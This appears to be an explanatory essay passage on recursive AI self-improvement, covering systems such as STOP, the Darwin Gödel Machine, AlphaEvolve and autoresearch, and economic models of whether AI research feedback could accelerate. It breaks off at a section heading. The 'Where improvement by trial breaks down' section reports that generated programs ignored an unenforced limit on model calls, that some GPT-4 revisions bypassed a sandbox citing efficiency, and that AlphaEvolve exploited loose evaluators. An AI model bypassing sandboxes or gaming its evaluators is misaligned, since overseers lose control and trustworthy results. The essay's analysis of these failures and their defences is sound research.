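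The first agent could give its successor a weaker logic, whose soundness T can prove, but the successor would then have to give its own successor an even weaker one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the set-up as a sequence of agents, each of which must prove that creating the next one serves the goal. A sequence in which each agent can prove less than the one before isn't a promising path to superintelligence.

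Logicians have found partial ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses restricting the successor so that it may think but not act. The first agent can then use its successor's reasoning while keeping control of what happens. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean that it cannot change some parts of its code. The same paper reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent, and offers two new logics that avoid it.

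The discussion so far concerns a successor that uses the same reasoning as its maker. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder problem, in which the successor is more intelligent than its maker and must still be trustworthy. The maker may not fully understand its own goals, so it could struggle to specify what the successor should preserve.

How much the obstacle matters depends on the goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that recent AI has succeeded through statistical learning, not logic, and that a proof about the outside world rests on assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. The objection seems right about capability, because a laboratory can build a stronger model without proving anything about it. But it does little to help anyone who wants a guarantee that holds through a thousand generations, since a small chance of error at each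 step would add up.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Once a system is allowed to test its changes, a self-improvement loop becomes easy to build. Zelikman and colleagues built an early one, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), in 2023 with GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. STOP improves a short program called an improver.

1. The improver takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks the model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score.
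2. STOP scores the improver itself by its average result on a set of tasks.
3. It then gives the improver its own code to improve, with that average as the score.
4. The winning version becomes the new improver, and the process repeats.

Running each improver on itself produces the next one: *I*<sub>t</sub> = *I*<sub>t−1</sub>(*û*, *I*<sub>t−1</sub>, *L*), where *L* is the language model and *û* is the average score.

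Zelikman and colleagues first tried this on a puzzle in which a program must find a hidden pattern in strings of bits, some of them wrongly labelled. With GPT-4, average performance rose over the first few rounds. They then tested one of the better improvers, taken after four rounds, on five tasks that had not been used to improve it, and it beat the original on all five. Its score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent on a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. GPT-4 also proposed some search strategies that, as far as Zelikman and colleagues knew, nobody had applied to language models until after its training data ended.

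Weaker models did not manage this. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs improved performance by at least 3 per cent, and average performance fell. This fits the idea of a seed AI, which must reach a minimum level of skill before its changes help more than they harm. GPT-4 was above that level for this task.

Scoring a single improver takes a lot of computation, because it has to be run on every task, with many calls to the model each time. People chose the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds and the limits on model calls. Zelikman and colleagues say STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself never changed. They also doubt that its scaffolds were better than those experts wrote by hand.

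### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, works on a larger program. It starts with a simple coding agent, a scaffold that lets a language model run commands and edit files. Because the agent is made of code, it can edit itself. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats five steps.

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
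2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It edits a copy of its own code to add that feature, which creates a new agent.
4. The system runs the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source Python software. The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were ones a good software engineer might make, such as viewing a file by line numbers, replacing a specific piece of text instead of a whole file, and making several attempts and picking the best.

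The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, or roughly eight hours per round with two rounds running in parallel, and the model fees were significant. The best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had confirmed, but was still behind the best commercial agents.

To test whether the self-improvement mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version's gains soon tapered off. Another version had no archive and always built on the latest agent, so one bad change could hold back everything after it. The first comparison is good evidence that improving the agents also made them better at making further improvements, at least for this kind of work.

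The improvements also carried over to other tests. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent from the Polyglot run gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 per cent compared with the starting agent's 20.0 per cent.

Some of the measured gain is probably luck, however, because the highest scorer among dozens of agents on a small test tends to be lucky as well as good. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both.

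People still controlled much of the process. The language model stayed the same throughout the SWE-bench run, and Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmarks, the rule for selecting parents and the rules for the archive. Some other systems leave less of this to people. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two more. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. This fits the DGM's results, in which two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task, so it doesn't need a separate two-week run.

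### AlphaEvolve

STOP and the DGM improve themselves directly. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves whatever program a user gives it. It has improved parts of the software and hardware that Google uses to train AI. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe its loop in *AlphaEvolve*.

1. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any candidate and gives it one or more scores.
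2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from a database, along with some other past attempts as inspiration.
3. A language model reads these programs with their scores and proposes specific edits.
4. The evaluator scores the edited program, and the program goes into the database.

The first version used two Gemini models, a fast one to propose many ideas and a stronger one to occasionally propose better ones. Novikov and colleagues say it is feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate.

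AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications. A method based on Volker Strassen's work of 1969 takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but those can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of them takes about three ordinary multiplications, so the method does not speed up AI training, which uses ordinary numbers. In all, AlphaEvolve improved the best known method for 14 sizes of matrix.

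Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. One new result is an arrangement of 593 equal spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions, where the aim is to fit as many as possible. Some of the improvements are tiny, such as from 1.5098 to 1.5053 on one figure and from 0.380926 to 0.380924 on another.

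In a larger test, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), including the mathematician Terence Tao, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. For many of them, they had it evolve a program that searches for an answer, so that one slow call to a language model could start a fast search through millions of candidates. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. On one fairly simple problem, beating the best published result cost a few dollars in model fees. In one case, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved it correct, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

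They also report that AlphaEvolve works best when small changes produce small, measurable gains. It was good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to look for, but they think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

Expert help made a large difference. On one problem about sets of points in a finite geometry, AlphaEvolve's first results were much worse than the best known. When Georgiev and colleagues told it how good a solution was possible, but not how to find one, its results improved at once and eventually matched that level. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system, reports that subject experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. The few hours of set-up can therefore understate the human work involved, because someone may have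 to keep revising the question after seeing the answers.

AlphaEvolve's use inside Google is the part most relevant to recursive self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement, gives these results:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.
- A routine for multiplying large matrices in Gemini became 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Work that had taken experts weeks took days of automated experiments.
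- A routine for attention, an operation in most language models, ran up to 32.5 per cent faster.
- AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and Google put the change into an upcoming version.

Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, so in the second result the system sped up the training of the model it runs on. The gain was small because, by Amdahl's law, speeding up one routine can save no more than the time that routine takes. If a 23 per cent speed-up of the routine saved only 1 per cent of total training time, the routine must have accounted for roughly 5 per cent of that time, which is the most that any speed-up of it could have saved. Larger gains have to come from speeding up many routines or from a better training method.

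A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool in designing the next generation of AI chips. It says the system took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that used to take people months. These are Google's claims about a product it now sells. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), two Google managers, announced a private preview for customers, and Google made the system generally available in July 2026.

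The method does not depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that automates experiments on how to train a language model (Karpathy, 2026). It runs on a single graphics chip and repeats a short cycle.

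1. A coding agent reads the script that trains a small language model and thinks of a change.
2. It edits the script and trains the model for five minutes.
3. It measures how well the model predicts text that was not in its training data. The score is in bits per byte, and a lower score is better.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. If not, it restores the old script.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour. VentureBeat reports that the agent completed 126 in one overnight run. *Auto-research*, by the newsletter writer adlrocha, describes a session of ten and a half hours that improved the score by 2.82 per cent. The biggest single gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text that the model processes before each adjustment of its weights. The agent also found that part of the model lacked a standard safeguard against overfitting, an omission that skilled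 developers had missed for months. The software company Verdent, drawing on VentureBeat's coverage, describes a longer run in which the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept around 20. Together, those it kept reduced the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or by about 11 per cent.

Renting one such chip costs a few dollars an hour, so two days of experiments would cost perhaps a hundred dollars, plus the fees for the agent. According to the technology blog techntrek (2026), the agent may not change the program that prepares the data, the set of installed software packages or the code that calculates the score. Karpathy also fixed the five-minute limit and the choice of score, and a person writes the agent's instructions.

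The same approach works on software unrelated to AI. The programmer Simon Willison describes in a blog post (Willison, 2026) how Shopify's chief executive used a variant of autoresearch to speed up the company's system for generating web pages. The new version did its main work 53 per cent faster.

Autoresearch improves a training method, so it is closer than STOP or the DGM to what AI laboratories do. But the agent runs on a much larger commercial model than the small one it trains, and its discoveries don't change the larger model's weights. For this to become self-improvement, someone would have to show that the discoveries also work at full size and then use them to train the next large model.

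### Where improvement by trial breaks down

A system that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep changes that score well only because of a fault in the scoring. Suppose that one candidate change in 500 triggers such a fault and gets top marks. A run of 700 candidates then has about a 75 per cent chance of including at least one of these changes. The search will treat that change as its best result and build on it, without any intent to cheat.

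This happened to STOP on the bit-string puzzle, when one revised program returned its predictions in an unexpected format and the scoring code calculated an accuracy of more than 1,000 per cent. At one stage, Zelikman and colleagues asked for a limit on the number of model calls but did not enforce it. Programs that ignored the limit did better, so STOP selected them. They also asked GPT-4 for 10,000 revisions of the improver, whose code contained an instruction to run only inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. Of these revisions, 0.42 per cent bypassed the sandbox, often with a comment giving efficiency as the reason. The rate for GPT-3.5 was 0.12 per cent. Adding a warning did not reduce the rate for either model.

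Georgiev and colleagues saw a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve. Some of their evaluators checked a condition only approximately, for example by testing whether a function was positive at a limited set of points. A program could then get a high score with a function that was negative between those points. Designing a very robust evaluator was therefore an important part of the work.

Exact checks are the best defence. When AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply matrices, the evaluator rounded the numbers in each candidate to whole or half numbers, so that a method could not pass by being nearly right. Tests kept out of the search also help, as the DGM's results on a second benchmark show. Karpathy put the scoring code off limits. A system that relies on tests needs at least one that it cannot change, whereas a Gödel machine could in principle change all of its software because it relies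 on proof. No exact test exists for much of what people want from AI, such as good judgement about which research to pursue.

Gains can also level off. The easiest improvements tend to come first, and each one leaves less to fix in the same code. Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether a longer DGM run would keep improving. STOP's published gains cover only a few rounds, and about 97 per cent of the changes in autoresearch's two-day run brought no lasting benefit. Published runs have been too short to show whether improvement would continue.

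The other limit is that the language model usually stays the same. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from their SWE-bench run and replaced its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its score rose from 50.0 to 59.5 per cent without further self-improvement, because Anthropic had trained a better model in the ordinary way. The scaffold still mattered, since the starting agent scored only 19.0 per cent with the newer model. But a scaffold can only draw out abilities that the model already has, so improving the scaffold will eventually add little.

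Zhang and colleagues would like a future version of their system to rewrite its own training script and use it to train a new model. They left this out because training a large model takes so much computation and would have made the experiment far more complicated. Adding this step would bring the loop much closer to the one Good described, but each round would take as long as a training run.

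## When each improvement makes the next one easier

Good's explosion requires each improvement to yield enough to sustain the next. Economists have long studied a similar process, in which inventions help people make further inventions. Their models give a fairly simple test of whether such a process speeds up or dies away. Much of the quantitative argument about an intelligence explosion now concerns whether one number is greater than 1.

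### Jones's model of research

That number is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay fixed. If a laboratory hires 1 per cent more researchers and makes discoveries 0.6 per cent faster, the elasticity of discovery with respect to researchers is 0.6. When the output is a power of the input, as in *Y* = *X*<sup>0.6</sup>, the elasticity equals the exponent. Doubling the number of researchers would then multiply the rate of discovery by 2<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 1.52.

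Several recent models of self-improving AI start from a theory of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Its central equation, as Ord writes it, is

*dA*/*dt* = δ *L*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>1−β</sup>

For AI, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *dA*/*dt* is the rate at which it rises. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ reflects how productive each one is.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. Two researchers may try the same idea without knowing it, and a large team spends time keeping its members informed. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. Doubling the number of researchers doubles their output if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is lower.

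The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find, which economists call fishing out. If β were zero, *dA*/*dt* would rise in proportion to *A*. The same staff would then take equally long to find each further 1 per cent of efficiency, and efficiency would grow exponentially. If β is above zero, *dA*/*dt* rises less than proportionally with *A*. Every doubling of efficiency then cuts the percentage growth rate by 24 per cent if β is 0.4, and by 43 per cent if β is 0.8.

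A research staff of fixed size therefore makes slower and slower progress in this model. Technology can still grow steadily if the number of researchers keeps growing. For example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.8, the number of researchers has to rise by 4 per cent a year for technology to improve by 3 per cent a year. Jones suggested that this is roughly what happened, because better technology allowed the population to grow exponentially and the larger population kept technology growing.

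### When the researchers are software

It takes decades for better technology to produce more human researchers. With AI researchers, the same feedback could be much quicker. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people and that they do all of it. If they find a way to make their own software twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them. The amount of research labour is then *L* = *C* · *A*, where *C* is the compute available. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

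*dA*/*dt* = δ *C*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

The additional λ in the exponent of *A*, which is 1+λ−β, comes from the growing number of AI researchers. If compute stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. This rate rises with efficiency when λ is larger than β and falls when λ is smaller. When λ equals β, the exponent is 1, the extra researchers offset the scarcer ideas, and efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate.

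The same equation implies that each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases, both with λ = 0.6 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of *A* | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.15 times |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
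| Time for all ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

In both columns, ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, and ideas get harder to find. Yet progress speeds up in one column and slows down in the other. A sceptic therefore has to show that the returns to AI research diminish fast enough to outweigh the growth in AI labour, not just that they diminish.

Many writers express the same test as a ratio, λ/β, which is the return to research. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a forum essay, defines it as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research doubles. It is 1.5 in the first case above and 0.75 in the second. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, too, progress accelerates only if this ratio is above 1.

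Ord points out that because *A* measures efficiency, the equation describes a rapidly growing number of equally able workers rather than growing intelligence. He calls this a "labour explosion". He thinks it gives something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But some of the model's other assumptions favour faster growth. It assumes that AI does all the research and that a shortage of compute for experiments doesn't hold it back. It also treats efficiency gains in training and in running a model as the same, although a method that halves the compute needed for training may not halve the compute needed for use.

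### Arguments about the size of the returns

Before anyone had data on AI research, people used evolution, economic history and chess to argue about its returns. Yudkowsky started with a nuclear reactor, but only as an illustration. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split atoms and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new neutrons per neutron, is above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1. The first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of only 1.0006, but its neutron count doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut it down.

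Yudkowsky asked how much more thinking ability an AI system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He set out an argument for each of three answers.

- **The returns are too low.** Most interesting problems have an exponentially large number of possible solutions, so a great deal more thinking brings only slightly better results. Suppose that *w* units of work add log(*w*) units of ability. With *w* at 1,000, the first round adds 6.908 units. Reinvesting them raises the next result only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
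- **The returns are just high enough.** The world economy is full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI might gradually raise the growth rate without causing an explosion. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson.
- **The returns are very high.** Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed for the previous step. And people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent changes.

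Yudkowsky admits that his summary of human evolution is "incredibly oversimplified". It is also weak evidence about self-improvement, because early humans did not design their descendants' brains. Natural selection shaped those brains, and it did not get better at improving them as they became more intelligent. The history suggests that large gains in intelligence were possible, but it provides little evidence of how much easier each gain would make the next.

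Sceptics often cite chess. Yudkowsky reports that the computation a chess program needs grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead, while its rating rises in line with that number. A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy argues that designing machines may well be similar. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows roughly as *T* log(*T*) over time *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth. The elasticity here is 1/log(*A*), or about 0.14 when *A* is 1,000, far below the threshold.

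I would be wrong to treat chess as settling the matter, though, and so would anyone else.

A given gap in chess rating always means the same odds of winning, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds against a fixed opponent. Whether the returns look poor therefore depends on the scale. Yudkowsky also notes that chess programs have recently improved much faster than the hardware they run on. Running an old program on a bigger computer and writing a better program give different kinds of return, and a self-improving AI could do both.

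### What the history of research shows

Data from other industries are more useful than analogies, and they mostly support the sceptics' view. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites 2020 work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on industries from agriculture to semiconductors. In these industries, the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to existing technology is well below 1, and steady progress has required an ever-larger research effort.

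Thorstad uses the same pattern to argue against the singularity hypothesis. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, and that anyone who predicts sustained acceleration needs strong evidence that AI will be an exception. Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) quotes a related argument from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought a "complexity brake" would make further progress harder as scientists learned more about intelligence. Lambert expects similar friction to limit how much AI can speed up its own development, with more repetition and waste as developers add agents and compute.

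Thorstad is right that an explosion needs positive evidence, and Good did not provide any. But the industrial record is mainly evidence about β. More efficient AI software creates more AI researchers, unlike a better crop variety, which does not create more plant breeders. Someone could accept all of Bloom's data and still expect AI research to accelerate if λ is larger than β.

This distinction explains why two findings about software only seem to conflict. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) for the finding that software and AI algorithms do not meet the condition for acceleration without additional feedback. That finding leaves out the growth in AI labour. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the 2025 paper by Eth and Davidson, includes this growth and concludes that feedback could overcome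 diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by Davidson's employer, Forethought, similarly puts the chance that progress in software would accelerate after full automation at more than one half.

A newer estimate makes an explosion look less likely. According to Noah Smith's essay *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last, even though progress has accelerated. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. An explosion is still possible unless ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI labour can grow.

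A weakness of all the historical estimates is that they come from periods when people did nearly all the research, so they measure how much human researchers get in each other's way. Thousands of copies of one model might share information better than people do, or they might all produce the same ideas, which would lower λ. In the first case in the table above, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.3 would be enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown.

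### Cunningham and colleagues' feedback loop

Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and his co-authors try to measure the whole loop without first settling how human and AI labour combine. They ask whether AI progress has reached self-sustaining acceleration, meaning it would keep speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human researchers or chips, stopped growing. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), an earlier summary of the work, avoids "RSI" as a technical term because people use it for anything from slight feedback to full automation.

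Their baseline model has two ways for better algorithms to affect the search for still better ones. Existing algorithms can make new ones easier or harder to find, as in Jones's model. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call this second path the core feedback loop. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

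*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing algorithmic efficiency (1−β in Jones's equation), *b* is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to AI capability, and *c* is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. *b* and *c* are multiplied because efficiency raises capability, which then speeds up discovery. If 1 per cent more efficiency makes AI 2 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3 per cent, the core loop contributes 0.6. The sum on the left is the total elasticity. If *a* were 0.2, the total in this example would be 0.8, and progress would slow down unless people kept adding researchers or compute.

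To use real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the same ratio as before, λ/β in Jones's notation. The product must then exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

1. **Return to research.** When growth is steady, this equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be tripling every year, which gives ln(3)/ln(3) = 1.
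2. **Gain in capability from efficiency.** They compare models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the compute used to train them. A doubling of compute goes with about 4.5 more points, which is 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. Defining capability as *e* raised to the ECI score makes 6.5 the elasticity they need, and the choice of scale cancels out in the final product.
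3. **Gain in research effort from capability.** No one has measured this properly, so they work out how large it would have to be. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

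Cunningham and colleagues then estimate what the gain has actually been. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold uplift from using Claude. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold rise is about 9 per cent a point. Multiplying the three quantities gives

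1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59

This is below the threshold of 1. To reach it, the same 16 points would have had to make Anthropic's research nearly 12 times as productive.

A loop with a strength of 0.59 can still make a large difference. If an outside input such as extra researchers raises algorithmic efficiency by 1 per cent, the loop eventually adds another 0.59 per cent, then 0.35 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 per cent. If outside inputs grow steadily, progress could end up more than twice as fast as without the loop. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, even the rough doubling in pace at Anthropic that METR reported in November 2026 does not by itself put the loop above the threshold.

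### Which inputs are guesses

Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration "very rough", and small changes to it change the results considerably. The table below uses their method and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.59 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.23 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows by half each year | 0.22 |
| Research inputs grow fivefold a year | 0.40 |
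| AI has only doubled researchers' productivity | 0.28 |
| The fourfold uplift applies to a third of research effort | 0.19 |

The growth of algorithmic efficiency makes the largest difference. The threefold estimate is for pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates, from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold for the whole development process. The tenfold estimate would push the loop above 1. It isn't clear that this calibration would be better, because research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold, but it means the published evidence cannot rule out self-sustaining acceleration.

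The growth rate of research inputs is partly a guess, because no one outside the leading laboratories knows how they divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI for research. Their staff has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than algorithmic efficiency, the return to research is below 1.

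The 9 per cent figure is the weakest. It relies on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold figure also comes from the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point difference is for Claude Opus 4.8. Even if engineers' output did rise fourfold, research effort would not, because research also needs compute.

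But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year of progress, and the gain from the latest point may be larger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain per point keeps rising, the loop could pass the threshold even if the other two quantities stay the same.

They also suggest estimating this gain without asking engineers, by comparing the value of a better model with the value of running more copies of the existing one. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is worth roughly 16 to 35 per cent more copies. The effect on research then depends on how much of the research budget goes on running AI. At 35 per cent, a laboratory would have to spend about half its budget on running AI to reach the threshold, while at 16 per cent even the whole budget would not quite be enough. The underlying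 studies used different tasks and earlier models, so this is not strong evidence, but it does suggest that the threshold is hard to reach while AI accounts for a small part of research spending.

The figure of 6.5 is the best measured of the three quantities, but it assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale of training. There is evidence that many of them help large training runs more than small ones. If so, an AI with a fixed amount of compute would gain less from new algorithms than the calculation implies.

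The calibration also leaves out financial feedback, in which more capable AI brings in more revenue and investment to pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that these effects add to the core loop, so a loop of 0.59 would need about 0.41 from them to reach the threshold. The researchers have little evidence on how large this contribution is. The feedback would also take longer, because someone has to build the chips and data centres first.

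### Naam's lower estimate

In a September 2026 guest post on Smith's blog, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on Cunningham and colleagues' scale. Their own figure of 0.59 implies that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

Much of the difference probably comes from how much weight each gives to the uplift AI companies report. Cunningham and colleagues accept the fourfold figure for the sake of argument, to see whether even a generous number reaches the threshold. Naam gives more weight to what AI can finish alone. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which models working without human help completed only 86 per cent of research tasks shorter than 15 minutes. He also argues that returns diminish at every step of the loop.

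One adjustment can close most of the gap. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If the fourfold uplift applies to only that third of research effort, the loop's strength falls to 0.19, and it would have to be about 5.3 times stronger to reach 1. Naam may not have made this exact adjustment, but two reasonable readings of the same uplift can give results that differ by a factor of three.

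Naam's later post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is about the value of running many agents at once, and so about λ. He argues that more agents can solve many problems faster but add much less when a single problem is hard. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Cunningham and others at METR found a similar pattern when they had agents look for ways to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up.

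If this is typical, λ could be much lower for AI researchers than for people, and simply substituting AI labour into Jones's equation would overstate the chance of an explosion. But both results concern current agents, and a better model might use the extra copies more effectively. An AI that needed frequent human help could still raise a laboratory's output enough to pass the threshold, so Naam's figures on unaided work are only indirect evidence of the loop's strength.

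### Fast progress below the threshold

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by another route. He asks what happens to a small improvement as it passes through successive rounds of AI development, much as an epidemiologist asks how many people each infected person will infect. His "recursive reproduction number" is

*R* = χ*a*/σ

In this formula, *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder the remaining research becomes after the improvement. Suppose an improvement could make later research 10 per cent more productive, but laboratories can use only half of that benefit, and the remaining research becomes 4 per cent harder. *R* is 0.5 × 10/4, or 1.25, so the effects of the improvement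 grow from one round to the next. If laboratories could use only a quarter of the benefit, *R* would be 0.625 and the effects would fade.

Burtsev's test agrees with Jones's model when AI does all the research. If capability is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, χ*a* equals λ and σ equals β, so *R* is the familiar ratio λ/β. Burtsev's version adds the share of the benefit that gets through the laboratory, so faster review and better testing could strengthen the loop without any change to the AI.

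The basic speed of research does not appear in the formula, so a company that doubles its spending may progress faster while *R* stays below 1. *R* may also pass 1 while progress still looks ordinary. The shape of a benchmark curve is therefore poor evidence for or against self-sustaining acceleration. To detect it, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of AI contributes to the next and how quickly the remaining problems are getting harder. Burtsev also allows that *R* can rise above 1 for a while and then fall as the available improvements run out.

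Laboratories also learn from one another, so measuring each one separately may not be enough. Suppose two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's. Neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they would, because the combined figure is 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration combines Anthropic's reported uplift with growth rates for the whole industry, and does not separate what a laboratory gains from its own AI from what it learns from its rivals.

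## How fast the process could run

A feedback loop can pass the threshold and still take years to have much effect. In the accelerating case worked out above, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the first ten doublings of software efficiency took 5.8 years. The pace depends on the shape of the growth curve and on how long each cycle of the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time.

### Four shapes of growth

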